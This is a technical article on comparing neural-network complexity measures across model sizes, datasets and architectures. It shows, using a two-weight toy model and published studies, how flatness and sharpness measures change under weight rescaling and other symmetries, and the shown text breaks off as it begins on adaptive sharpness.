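# Comparing model complexity measures across model sizes, datasets and architectures

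## What it takes to compare the complexity of two models

A model complexity measure is a number that expresses how much structure a machine-learning model uses, or could use. Some kinds of model have settled measures, but neural networks do not. For decision trees, *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) describes the number of leaves and the depth of the tree as the accepted choices. The candidates for neural networks include the flatness of the loss around the trained weights, the number of weight directions that the data can determine, the learning coefficient (an exponent from algebraic geometry), and the number of bits needed to transmit a dataset using the network.

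Researchers almost always use complexity measures to make comparisons, such as whether a network became more complex halfway through training, or whether the larger of two networks found the simpler solution. But each candidate measure also depends on factors other than the network, such as the coordinates chosen for the weights, the amount of data and the tolerance of the measurement. Two networks can therefore get different values because of these factors rather than because of the networks themselves.

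### A network as a family of distributions

A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. For a fixed architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections), each setting of the weights gives one function. In most of the theory, the output is a probability distribution. An image classifier gives a probability for each label, and a language model gives one for each possible next word. An architecture with $d$ weights is then a family of distributions $p(y \mid x, w)$, indexed by a point $w$ in a $d$-dimensional space. *Dead Directions* (2026), a paper on the geometry of such families, describes a trained network as a single point in that space.

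Training moves the point so as to lower a loss. For $n$ examples the log loss is

$$L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w),$$

which is small when the network gave high probability to what actually occurred. Average over the whole data distribution $q$ instead of a sample, and the loss splits into two parts, an identity that *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) writes out:

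$$L(w) = K(w) + S, \qquad K(w) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x, w)}\right].$$

$K(w)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model's. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. $S$ is the entropy of the data, the part of the loss that no choice of weights can remove. Separating the two terms matters when the models have different datasets. Suppose one network reaches a loss of 0.50 on data with entropy 0.45, and another reaches 2.00 on data with entropy 1.98. The second network has the higher loss but is closer to its true distribution, with a divergence of 0.02 compared with 0.05 for the first.

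Two matrices describe the surroundings of a trained solution. The Hessian holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights, so it gives the local curvature in each direction. The Fisher information matrix,

$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_w \log p(y \mid x, w)\, \nabla_w \log p(y \mid x, w)^{\mathsf T}\right],$$

measures how sharply the predicted distribution responds when the weights move. At a point where the model reproduces the true distribution exactly, the Hessian of $K$ equals the Fisher matrix. Elsewhere they generally differ.

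Bayesian statistics replaces the single trained point with a spread of weights. It starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$, a density that encodes which weights are plausible before any data arrive, and reweights it by how well each $w$ fits. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey written for mathematicians, gives the general form with an extra factor $\beta$:

$$p_\beta(w) \propto \varphi(w)\, e^{-\beta n L_n(w)}.$$

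The parameter $\beta$ is called the inverse temperature. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior, $\beta = 0$ gives the prior, and a large $\beta$ concentrates the distribution on the best-fitting weights. When $\beta \neq 1$, the distribution is called a "tempered" posterior.

### A model with two weights

Most of what goes wrong in comparing complexity already goes wrong in a model small enough to work out by hand. Let

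$$f(x) = abx,$$

with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and loss $(ab-1)^2$. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, studies the general version of this model, with any loss that depends on the product of the weights, and reads it as a two-layer linear network with a single neuron. One weight scales the input and the other scales the result.

The loss $(ab-1)^2$ is a Kullback-Leibler divergence if the true output is $x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $1/2$, the model predicts $abx$ with the same noise, and the inputs have mean square 1. Two Gaussians with equal variance $\sigma^2$ and means $m_1$ and $m_2$ have divergence $(m_1 - m_2)^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which here is $(ab-1)^2x^2$ for each input and $(ab-1)^2$ on average.

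The loss is zero on the hyperbola $ab = 1$, where every point gives the same function, $f(x) = x$. The settings $(1, 1)$, $(10, 0.1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ produce the same output for every input, so no test of behaviour can distinguish them. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) uses the same curve as its toy model of rescaling.

The change $(a, b) \to (ta, b/t)$, for any nonzero $t$, moves a network along the curve. It is a symmetry because it changes the weights without changing the function. Large networks have many symmetries. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive $t$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $t$ doesn't change the function. A reparameterization changes how the weights are recorded, but not the weights themselves. For example, we could record the weight $a$ in new units as $a' = 10a$ and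 write the model as $f(x) = (a'/10)\,bx$. The network at $(1,1)$ is then labeled $(10,1)$, but its weights in the original units are still $(1,1)$.

The Fisher matrix of this model is

$$F(a,b) = 2\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Fisher matrix of $f$ has determinant zero everywhere. On the curve of solutions, its eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is $(a, -b)$, which is tangent to the curve. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) defines a model as regular at $w$ if the Fisher matrix there is positive-definite and singular otherwise, and states that neural networks of virtually any architecture are singular. The one-weight model $g(x) = cx$, with loss $(c-1)^2$, can compute exactly the same functions as $f$ but is regular, with Fisher information 2. The classical large-sample formulas of statistics assume the regular case, where the loss is bowl-shaped around one isolated optimum,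 so they apply to $g$ but fail for $f$.

### Capacity and the complexity of one solution

In this literature, "complexity" can mean the capacity of a whole class of models, such as all the functions that one architecture can compute, or the complexity of one trained solution. The best-known measure of capacity is the VC dimension of a class of yes-or-no classifiers, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two meanings with the polynomials $ax^2 + bx + c$. The class is quadratic, but the member with $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = 1$ is a straight line. Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2021) give a neural network example in *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks*. A network of any size is only as complex as a linear model if every ReLU unit stays in its linear region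 on every valid input.

Hu and colleagues define capacity as the largest complexity that any member of the class attains. This definition fits the degree of a polynomial but not the VC dimension. A class containing only one function has VC dimension zero, however complex the function is, because a single function cannot label any point in two ways. So some capacity measures have no counterpart for individual solutions.

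Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, emphasize this difference between classes and individual models. A theorem guarantees that, with high probability, a model from a low-capacity class will have similar error on the training sample and on new data. They find no such theorem for properties of individual models, such as small weights or a short description, and argue that people have relied on the word "simplicity" in place of one. Levine describes a theorem of that kind for Bayesian prediction, though it does not directly cover networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method of repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations of why networks predict well. Whether one network is more complex than another is a separate question, and a measure could rank networks with perfect consistency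 without helping to predict their accuracy.

The number of parameters can overstate a model's capacity or greatly understate it. The functions $f(x) = abx$ and $g(x) = cx$ have the same capacity, though $f$ has two weights and $g$ has one. The classifiers that output the sign of $\sin(\omega x)$ have one weight, $\omega$, but infinite VC dimension, because $\omega$ can be chosen to match any labelling of arbitrarily many suitably placed points. For the usual networks, the count is a rough guide to capacity, but depth matters too. The bound that Szymanski and colleagues quote for piecewise-linear networks with $W$ weights and $L$ layers grows as $WL\log W$.

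Parameter count is a worse measure of the complexity of a single trained solution, because it doesn't change during training. Levine describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which large networks reached zero training error on random labels. If the same architecture is trained once on real labels and once on random ones, both solutions have the same number of parameters, even though one has learned a pattern and the other has memorized its labels. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls parameter counting "a poor proxy for model complexity", arguing that what matters is how the parameters control the function. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) likewise treats the count as only a coarse indicator of how complex a particular learning problem is.

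Measured complexity may even fall as a network grows. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tracks a measure called Riemannian Dimension in fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and in convolutional networks trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10). The measure fell as the networks grew wider or deeper, and it was about a thousand times smaller than the VC dimension. This is suggestive, but it relies on one measure and is informative only to the extent that the measure can be validly compared across network sizes.

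### Three kinds of comparison

The easiest case is a pair of checkpoints, which are saved copies of one network from a single training run. They share an architecture, coordinates and data, and differ only in their weights. But some of that difference may be movement along a symmetry. Gan proves a case of this for two weights, $a$ and $b$, that enter the loss only through their product. In place of the squared loss $(ab-1)^2$, the proof uses a class of losses that includes binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no classification. Gradient descent with a large step size, started near a solution where $a^2 + b^2$ is large, drifts towards solutions where that sum is smaller. A measure that depends on $a^2 + b^2$ would show a trend, even though the product $ab$, and so the function, ends close to where it began.

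Comparing models is harder when the same architecture has been trained twice in different ways, for example with different random seeds or learning rates. The weight spaces still match, but the solutions may lie in unrelated parts of them, with the hidden units in a different order. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an introductory post on the learning coefficient, explains that comparing weights directly fails because very different weights can give the same function and very similar weights can give different ones. Comparing losses doesn't help much either, because different functions can reach the same loss. The post instead proposes comparing invariants, as mathematicians do when classifying spaces, and presents the learning coefficient as the most principled of them. An invariant can show that two models differ if its values differ, but equal values don't show that the models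 are the same.

Models that differ in size, architecture or dataset are the hardest to compare. They share no weight space, so one model's weights cannot be subtracted from the other's. Hu and colleagues say that complexity measures for different model frameworks usually cannot be compared directly, but that models of different sizes within one framework can be. This is sound for capacity, because a deeper network can imitate a shallower one of the same width by letting its extra layers pass their input through unchanged, so added depth cannot reduce capacity. The argument does not extend to trained solutions, because a measure that sums contributions from every weight direction has more terms in the larger network, whatever that network has learned.

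Researchers cannot simply avoid the hardest case, because their own standards require it. Szymanski and colleagues list three conditions that Neyshabur and colleagues set in 2017 for a measure meant to explain why large networks predict well. The measure should be lower for networks trained on real labels than for networks trained on random ones, which requires comparing across datasets. It should also be able to fall as the number of parameters rises, which requires comparing across sizes. Only the remaining condition, that the measure should track accuracy on new data among networks with zero training error, can be tested within one architecture and one dataset.

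### When a comparison is meaningful

Psychologists and physicists faced a version of this problem long before large networks existed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies this classification to AI and gives the examples in the table.

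| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | Example in AI | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any relabelling | type of architecture | A and B are of different types |
| Ordinal | any increasing function | rank on a leaderboard | A is above B |
| Interval | $x \to kx + l$, with $k > 0$ | a capability score with an arbitrary zero | the gap from A to B is twice the gap from B to C |
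| Ratio | $x \to kx$, with $k > 0$ | parameter count, training time | A is twice B |

In *Basic measurement theory*, a 1963 handbook chapter, Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes turned this into a test for statements. They count a numerical statement as meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible change of scale. For example, if yesterday's maximum temperature was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110, the ratio is 1.10, but in centigrade it is 1.15. "Today is 1.10 times as hot as yesterday" is therefore neither true nor false until the scale is specified. A ratio of temperature differences is the same on both scales, so a claim about that ratio is meaningful, though it may still be false. *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022), part of a dispute over how to score search engines, stresses that the criterion concerns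 invariance rather than truth, meaning that the conclusion should not depend on whether one measured in metres or feet.

Suppes and Zinnes note in a footnote that invariance under changes of scale may not be enough. In classical mechanics, one might also require that a statement still hold in a coordinate system moving at constant velocity. Complexity measures need a similar extension, because the sample, the measurement settings and the coordinates of the weights are all arbitrary choices made before the units of the final number.

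These choices fall into two groups. A nuisance choice does not reflect any property of the model. Examples are the units in which someone records a weight, the order of the hidden units, and which of several equivalent weight settings training happened to reach. A question-setting choice, such as the data distribution, the sample size or the loss tolerance, defines the question being asked. A hundred examples determine fewer weight directions than a million do, and both counts are correct answers to different questions, so no formula can convert one into the other. A comparison of two models is meaningful if its truth does not depend on any nuisance choice, and if the question-setting choices are reported and are the same for both models.

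The squared size of the weights, $a^2 + b^2$, fails as a complexity measure because its ranking of models depends on the units of the weights. In the two-weight model, it is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and 4.25 at $(0.5, 2)$, so $(0.5, 2)$ looks more complex, although both points compute $f(x) = x$. If we record the first weight as $a' = 10a$, the same two networks score 101 and 29, and the order reverses.

Even a poor measure can pass the test. One that assigns the same number to every network passes, and so does the parameter count, which even has a ratio scale but is a poor measure of what a network has learned. The test rules out claims that have no definite truth value, but it does not identify the best of the measures that pass.

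The requirements for a measure also depend on the strength of the comparison. "A is more complex than B" stays true under any increasing change of scale, such as taking logarithms, but "A is twice as complex as B" requires a measure with a non-arbitrary zero. Log loss has the wrong zero for ratios because it includes the entropy of the data. If that entropy is 0.9, two networks with losses of 1.0 and 1.2 differ by 20% in loss but by a factor of three in divergence (0.1 and 0.3). The difference is 0.2 on both measures. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* is mainly concerned with whether estimates of the learning coefficient put networks in the right order, which is the weaker kind of claim.

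Comparing averages over several training runs requires a measure that does more than rank the runs. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (2025) gives the general result that comparing arithmetic means is meaningless on an ordinal scale. Suppose three runs of architecture A score 1, 4 and 16, and three runs of architecture B score 5, 6 and 7. A has the higher mean, 7 against 6. Taking square roots preserves the order of all six runs, but B then has the higher mean, 2.44 against 2.33. B has the higher median in both cases. Stevens knew that psychologists averaged ordinal scores anyway. He did not want to ban the practice, because it often led to fruitful results, but he advised caution about the conclusions.

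## Flatness and the effect of rescaling the weights

The sharpness of a trained solution is how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly away from it, and flatness is the opposite. Many researchers take a flat solution to be a simple one. But sharpness has the same weakness as the squared size of the weights, because it can differ greatly between two networks that compute the same function.

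### Measures of sharpness

Let $H$ be the Hessian at a minimum $w$. A small step $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$, so the eigenvalues of $H$ describe the curvature completely. The usual measures reduce them to one number, or measure the rise directly:

- The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the steepest direction.
- The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so it adds up the curvature over all directions.
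- The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. If they are all positive, the region where the loss rises by less than a small $\epsilon$ has a volume proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det H}$.
- The worst-case rise is the largest increase in the loss within a ball of radius $\rho$ around $w$.
- The average rise is the expected increase when every weight receives independent Gaussian noise of variance $\rho^2$.

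*Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) points out that, near a minimum, the worst-case rise is closely related to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian $H$, and the average rise to its trace. For small $\rho$, the two rises are about $\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$ and $\tfrac12\rho^2\operatorname{tr}H$. These approximations fail at larger radii, and *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) reports that the small-radius and finite-radius versions can differ substantially in how well they explain accuracy on new data. The choice of radius therefore affects what is being measured. *On the geometry of flat minima* (Josz, 2025) notes that the field has no agreed definition of flatness, even when the Hessian is known.

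### The argument that flat minima generalize

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, set out the argument in the mid-1990s, and they expanded it in a 1997 journal article. It has four steps:

1. A minimum is flat if it lies in a large connected region of weights where the training error stays below a fixed tolerance.
2. Inside such a region the weights need not be exact. If each weight $w_i$ can move by $\Delta w_i$ in either direction while the error stays tolerable, then it takes about $B = \sum_i -\log \Delta w_i$ bits to describe the weights.
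3. A network whose weights take fewer bits to describe is simpler.
4. Simpler networks make smaller errors on new data. This is the principle of minimum description length.

They also had to assume that good solutions for the training sample lie close to good solutions for the whole distribution, and that the good solutions for the whole distribution are not sharp. They trained networks to minimize the error plus a multiple of $B$. On a noisy classification task with 200 training examples, where the lowest possible error rate on new points is 9.27%, ten ordinary networks had error rates 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that minimum. Ten networks trained with the new method were all within 0.25 points of it. The method also switched off unneeded hidden units, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from flatness rather than pruning.

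Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, revived the argument to explain why practitioners got less accurate networks when they computed each gradient on a large batch of examples. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training set. The two versions fitted the training data about equally well, but the large-batch versions were 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points less accurate on test data. Their sharpness, measured as the largest rise in loss within a small box around the solution divided by one plus the loss at the solution, was between 9 and 220 times as large.

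The association is strong, but their own follow-up experiments weaken the case that sharpness causes lower accuracy. When they enlarged the training set with flipped, rotated and shifted images, the large-batch networks still had sharpness scores above 100 on all four image tasks, yet they were more accurate than the small-batch networks on two of them. The small-batch networks in the main experiment had sharpness scores between 1 and 30.

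Sterkenburg and colleagues reject the step from simplicity to accuracy. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that whether flat solutions generalize well depends on the data and the architecture. Flatness provably implies good generalization in some two-layer ReLU networks, but in others some of the flattest solutions generalize badly, though training methods that seek flat solutions sometimes still generalize well. Comparing complexity, however, relies on the step from flatness to bits, which the rescaling symmetry invalidates.

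### Rescaling a ReLU network

The counterexample comes from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and let $\theta_1$ be the weights into that layer and $\theta_2$ the weights out of it. Multiplying $\theta_1$ by a positive number $c$ and dividing $\theta_2$ by $c$ applies the ReLU symmetry to every hidden unit at once, so

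$$L(\theta_1, \theta_2) = L(c\,\theta_1, \theta_2/c)$$

for every setting of the weights. Differentiating both sides twice gives the Hessian at the rescaled point in terms of the blocks of the original one:

$$H(c\,\theta_1, \theta_2/c) = \begin{pmatrix} H_{11}/c^2 & H_{12} \\ H_{21} & c^2 H_{22} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal blocks don't change, because their factors of $c$ and $1/c$ cancel. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) derives the same law for the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, a common substitute for the Hessian, so switching to that approximation doesn't help.

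If the two diagonal blocks have traces $T_1$ and $T_2$, the trace after rescaling is $T_1/c^2 + c^2T_2$. When both are positive, this grows without limit as $c$ approaches infinity or zero. Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. So if network A is flatter than network B, we can rescale A until it is sharper than B without changing its predictions. Rescaling cannot reduce the trace below $2\sqrt{T_1T_2}$, however.

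In the two-weight model $f(x) = abx$ with loss $(ab-1)^2$, the Hessian on the curve of solutions is

$$H = 2\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $0$ and $2(a^2+b^2)$. The table compares two solutions that both compute $f(x) = x$.

| Measure | At $(1, 1)$ | At $(10, 0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 4 | 200.02 |
| Trace | 4 | 200.02 |
| Determinant | 0 | 0 |
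| Worst-case rise, $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.021 | 1.00 |
| Average rise, $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.020 | 1.00 |

The flattest solutions are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, as Jacobsen and Arvanitidis (2025) note for the same loss in *Monge SAM*. The fiftyfold ratio depends partly on the radius $\rho$. The exact average rise is $\rho^2(a^2+b^2) + \rho^4$, so at $\rho = 1$ the two values are 3 and 101, a ratio of about 34.

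The worst-case rise at $(10, 0.1)$ occurs because a ball of radius 0.1 around that point reaches $b = 0$, where the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is 1. Dinh and colleagues apply the same idea to larger networks by shrinking one layer until the ball includes a point where that layer's weights are all zero. They could not construct a similar example for a variant, also used by Keskar and colleagues, that searches for the largest rise only within a random low-dimensional subspace.

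The determinant fails differently, because it is zero at both points. The curvature along the curve of solutions is zero, and one zero eigenvalue makes the whole product zero. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes how each of the $m$ hidden units in a larger network can have its own scale factor, which generally gives at least $m$ directions of zero curvature. The volume of the low-loss region also fails as a measure, because it can be infinite. In the two-weight model, the region where the loss stays below $\epsilon$ is a strip around the hyperbola, which narrows so slowly as it runs outwards that its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove the corresponding result for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, so by this measure all minima of these networks are equally and infinitely flat.

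Researchers have tried to repair the determinant measure by leaving out the small eigenvalues. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, mentions a version that multiplies only the largest $k$. With $k = 1$ in the two-weight model, this product is again $2(a^2+b^2)$. Another version divides each eigenvalue by the strength of the penalty on large weights. Its proponents argue that the ratio stays the same when the weights are rescaled, but Granziol objects that this penalty is normally fixed during training, so the ratio changes whenever the eigenvalue does.

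Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's bit count $B$ fares better on the two-weight model. Going from $(1,1)$ to $(10, 0.1)$, the tolerance for $a$ grows tenfold and the tolerance for $b$ shrinks tenfold, so the sum of their logarithms stays the same. The changes cancel only when there are as many incoming weights as outgoing ones. In their approximate formula, multiplying $n_1$ incoming weights by $c$ and dividing $n_2$ outgoing weights by $c$ lowers $B$ by $(n_1-n_2)\log c$. If a ReLU unit has 784 incoming weights, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, and 10 outgoing weights, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones supposedly makes the description 774 bits shorter. This error arises because $B$ counts the bits needed for each weight's precision but not for its size. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's experiments used sigmoid units, which don't have this rescaling symmetry, so the problem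 arises only when the argument is applied to ReLU networks.

Rescaling can change whether a network counts as flat even if the definition allows a few large eigenvalues, because it can make many eigenvalues large. In a network with several layers, each layer can be rescaled by its own factor as long as the factors multiply to one. Dinh and colleagues show that if the Hessian has rank $r$ and the smallest layer has $n_{\min}$ weights, then for any chosen bound, some rescaling makes at least $r - n_{\min}$ eigenvalues exceed it.

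### Changing the coordinates instead of the weights

Dinh and colleagues also make an argument about reparameterization, which people often confuse with the one about rescaling. If $\theta = g(\eta)$ for new coordinates $\eta$, and $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives of $g$, then the Hessian $H$ at a minimum becomes $J^{\mathsf T}HJ$.

This argument does not depend on symmetry. The one-weight model $g(x) = cx$ with loss $(c-1)^2$ has a single minimum, with curvature 2. If we write $c = u^3$, the curvature with respect to $u$ at the same minimum is 18. A change of coordinates can also reverse a ranking between networks that compute different functions. Suppose another loss has minima at $c = 1$ and $c = 8$, with curvatures 10 and 2. In terms of $u$, the curvatures are 90 and 288, because the new coordinate stretches the two regions by different amounts.

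Researchers could remove most of the practical force of the argument about coordinates by agreeing to measure curvature in the coordinates that their software uses. This would not address the argument about rescaling, because $(1,1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ are different points in the same coordinates.

Some popular changes of coordinates also create new symmetries. Weight normalization writes a weight vector as $w = s\,v/\lVert v\rVert$, with a separate scale $s$ and direction $v$. Changing the length of $v$ then changes the curvature with respect to $v$ but leaves the function the same. Measuring sensitivity to the inputs instead of the weights does not fully avoid the problem because, as Dinh and colleagues point out, the gradient with respect to the inputs depends on how the data is preprocessed.

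### Other symmetries

ReLU rescaling is one of several symmetries in common architectures.

| Part of the network | Change that preserves the function | Effect on the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | put them in a different order | reorders rows and columns, same eigenvalues |
| ReLU unit | incoming weights times $c$, outgoing weights divided by $c$ | blocks scale by $1/c^2$ and $c^2$ |
| Weights before a normalization layer | multiply by $c$ | block scales by $1/c^2$ |
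| Queries and keys in attention | $Q \to QS$, $K \to KS^{-\mathsf T}$ | blocks change with $S$ |
| Softmax output layer | add one vector to every row | none |

Normalization layers matter most for interpreting the older experiments. Batch normalization subtracts the mean of a unit's input over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying the incoming weights by a positive $c$ multiplies both the input and its standard deviation by $c$, so the output stays the same (apart from the effect of a small constant added for numerical stability). Doubling these weights divides the curvature of the loss with respect to them by four. Unlike ReLU rescaling, this rescaling has no flattest point, so we can use it to make the loss look as flat or as sharp as we like with respect to these weights.

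All six networks of Keskar and colleagues used batch normalization. Their box allowed each weight $w_i$ to move by $\epsilon(|w_i|+1)$, which is nearly a fixed distance when weights are much smaller than 1. They found that the small-batch solutions lay roughly 3 to 10 times as far from their starting points as the large-batch ones. If the small-batch weights were also larger, that alone would have made those solutions score as flatter. Making the weights 3 to 10 times as large would reduce the curvature of the loss by a factor of 9 to 100, which would account for much of the observed difference. Distance from the start doesn't establish the size of the weights, so this is only a possible confound.

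Transformers have a much larger symmetry. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector of length $h$ for each token and compares them by inner products, so the queries and keys affect its output only through the product $QK^{\mathsf T}$. Multiplying the queries by any invertible $h \times h$ matrix $S$ and the keys by its inverse transpose therefore leaves the output unchanged. When $h = 64$, these transformations form a 4,096-dimensional family for each head. da Silva and colleagues suspect that this symmetry is why earlier studies found little correlation between sharpness and accuracy in transformers.

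*Intrinsic Interaction Geometry Controls the Low-Rank Complexity of Softmax Attention* (2026) gives a small example of the problem. Its complexity bound depends on how widely the queries and keys are spread. With three tokens, vectors of length two and $S = \operatorname{diag}(t, 1/t)$, the quantity in the bound is proportional to $t^2 + t^{-2}$. At $t = 10$ it is about 50 times its value at $t = 1$, though the attention pattern is the same. Many current transformers encode position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates, and *The Geometry of Semantic Space* (2026) observes that this breaks much of the symmetry. Multiplying both coordinates of a pair by $t$ in the queries and by $1/t$ in the keys still leaves the attention scores unchanged, because uniform scaling commutes with rotation.

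The softmax function, which turns a classifier's final scores (its logits) into probabilities, gives the same output when the same constant is added to every score. Adding the same vector to every row of the output layer's weight matrix therefore changes no probabilities. It doesn't change the Hessian either, because it shifts the weights without stretching them. But it can change measures that multiply curvature by the size of the weights, as some corrections for rescaling do. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, analyses one such measure, relative flatness. The shift doesn't affect the exact measure, but researchers often use an upper bound that contains the squared norm of the output weights, and the shift can make that bound arbitrarily large. Opazo also proves that a common convention in statistics, setting one class's row to zero to make it the reference, doubles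 the bound on average compared with weights whose rows sum to zero.

### Larger logits

The size of a classifier's logits can also distort measures of flatness under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Once a classifier is right about an example, enlarging its logits lowers the loss further and also flattens it. This isn't a symmetry, because the loss changes.

Suppose the two-weight model is a yes-or-no classifier, with $ab$ as the logit for a single example whose correct answer is yes. The predicted probability of yes is $p = 1/(1+e^{-ab})$, the loss is $-\log p$, and the trace of the Hessian is $(a^2+b^2)\,p(1-p)$. At $a = b = \sqrt2$ the logit is 2, $p$ is 0.88 and the trace is 0.42. At $a = b = \sqrt{10}$ the logit is 10, $p$ is 0.99995 and the trace is 0.0009. The larger weights alone would raise the trace fivefold, but $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially as the logit grows,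 so the trace falls even though the predicted class stays the same.

Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the comparison is about the classifiers' probabilities or their decisions. The two classifiers assign different probabilities, so they are different functions, and a measure can reasonably distinguish them. But if only their decisions matter, the size of the logits is irrelevant, and cross-entropy curvature mostly reflects confidence.

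Granziol predicted from this effect that weight decay, a penalty on large weights that usually improves accuracy, should make solutions sharper. The cleanest test, on MNIST, used logistic regression, which has no hidden layer and therefore no ReLU rescaling or batch normalization. As the penalty rose from zero to 0.0001 and then 0.0005, validation accuracy rose from 93.48% to 94% and then 94.08%, and the largest eigenvalue, a measure of sharpness, rose from 12.26 to 14.17 and then 15.84.

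The effect was larger in deep networks. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, weight decay raised the validation accuracy of a 164-layer residual network from 73.12% to 77.36%. The Frobenius norm of its Hessian (the square root of the sum of squared entries) grew by a factor of about 60. Training accuracy was about 99.9% both with and without weight decay. Logit size may not explain all of the increase in the norm, because weight decay also shrinks the weights in front of normalization layers, which raises the curvature even if the function stays the same.

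### Rescaling in ordinary training

One reply to Dinh and colleagues is that nobody trains a network and then multiplies one layer by a million. Granziol makes a version of this argument, pointing out that rescaling distorts gradients as badly as Hessians, yet gradient descent finds good solutions, and that the parameterization stays fixed throughout training. On this view, the existence of extreme but equivalent weight settings is little evidence about the solutions that training reaches.

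There is theory on the side of this reply. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) summarizes work showing that rescaling symmetries produce conserved quantities, which constrain the path that training takes. In the two-weight model, gradient descent with very small steps changes $a$ and $b$ at rates $-2(ab-1)b$ and $-2(ab-1)a$, so $a^2 - b^2$ never changes. Call this constant $k$. At a solution $ab = 1$, and therefore

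$$\operatorname{tr}H = 2(a^2+b^2) = 2\sqrt{k^2+4}.$$

A run that starts at $(0.5, 0.5)$ has $k = 0$ and ends with a trace of 4. A run would have to start with $k$ close to 100 to end with a trace near 200, and no standard initialization would produce that.

The flaw in the reply is that every run learns the same function, so by the same formula the final trace depends only on the starting point. A run from $(2, 0.1)$ ends with a trace of 8.9, more than twice that of the run from $(0.5, 0.5)$, and neither starting point is extreme. A factor of two can make a comparison between two networks wrong if the real difference between them is smaller. Larger steps break the conservation law, as in Gan's result on drift towards smaller $a^2+b^2$, but sharpness then depends on the step size instead.

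The size of the distortion in practice depends on the symmetry and the training recipe. Opazo measured the softmax shift in five residual networks trained conventionally on CIFAR-10. The bound started 10% to 12% above its smallest possible value for the same function, and weight decay brought it down towards that value. The reply is therefore roughly right for this symmetry and recipe. Opazo still maintains that a single counterexample shows that the bound is not a property of the function, however rarely training produces a large shift.

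The reply is weakest when the training recipe changes. Besides Granziol's results with weight decay, *A Function Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) compares image classifiers trained with and without weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization, a method that seeks low worst-case loss in a small ball around the weights. The regularized networks often ended at sharper minima and were often more accurate, better calibrated and more robust. This includes networks trained with sharpness-aware minimization, even though its purpose is to find flat solutions. Raw sharpness is most defensible for comparing networks that have similar loss and share an architecture, an initialization scheme and a training recipe. Even then, the size of the weights in each layer should be reported with it.

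Raw curvature does limit the step size in training. Near a minimum, gradient descent is stable only if its step size is below $2/\lambda_{\max}$, which is 0.5 at $(1,1)$ but about 0.01 at $(10, 0.1)$. Gradient descent works on the weights, so their scale matters here even though the two networks compute the same function.

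## Flatness measures that do not change under rescaling

Ordinary sharpness treats a step of 0.1 as the same size in every weight, however large the weight is. Most fixes make the step depend on the weights, so that rescaling the network also rescales the step. These fixes differ in which symmetries they cover and in what they still measure once a symmetry is removed.

### Steps in proportion to each weight

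Kwon and colleagues proposed adaptive sharpness in 2021. It moves each weight $w_i$ by an amount proportional to $|w_i|$. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, write the worst-case version as

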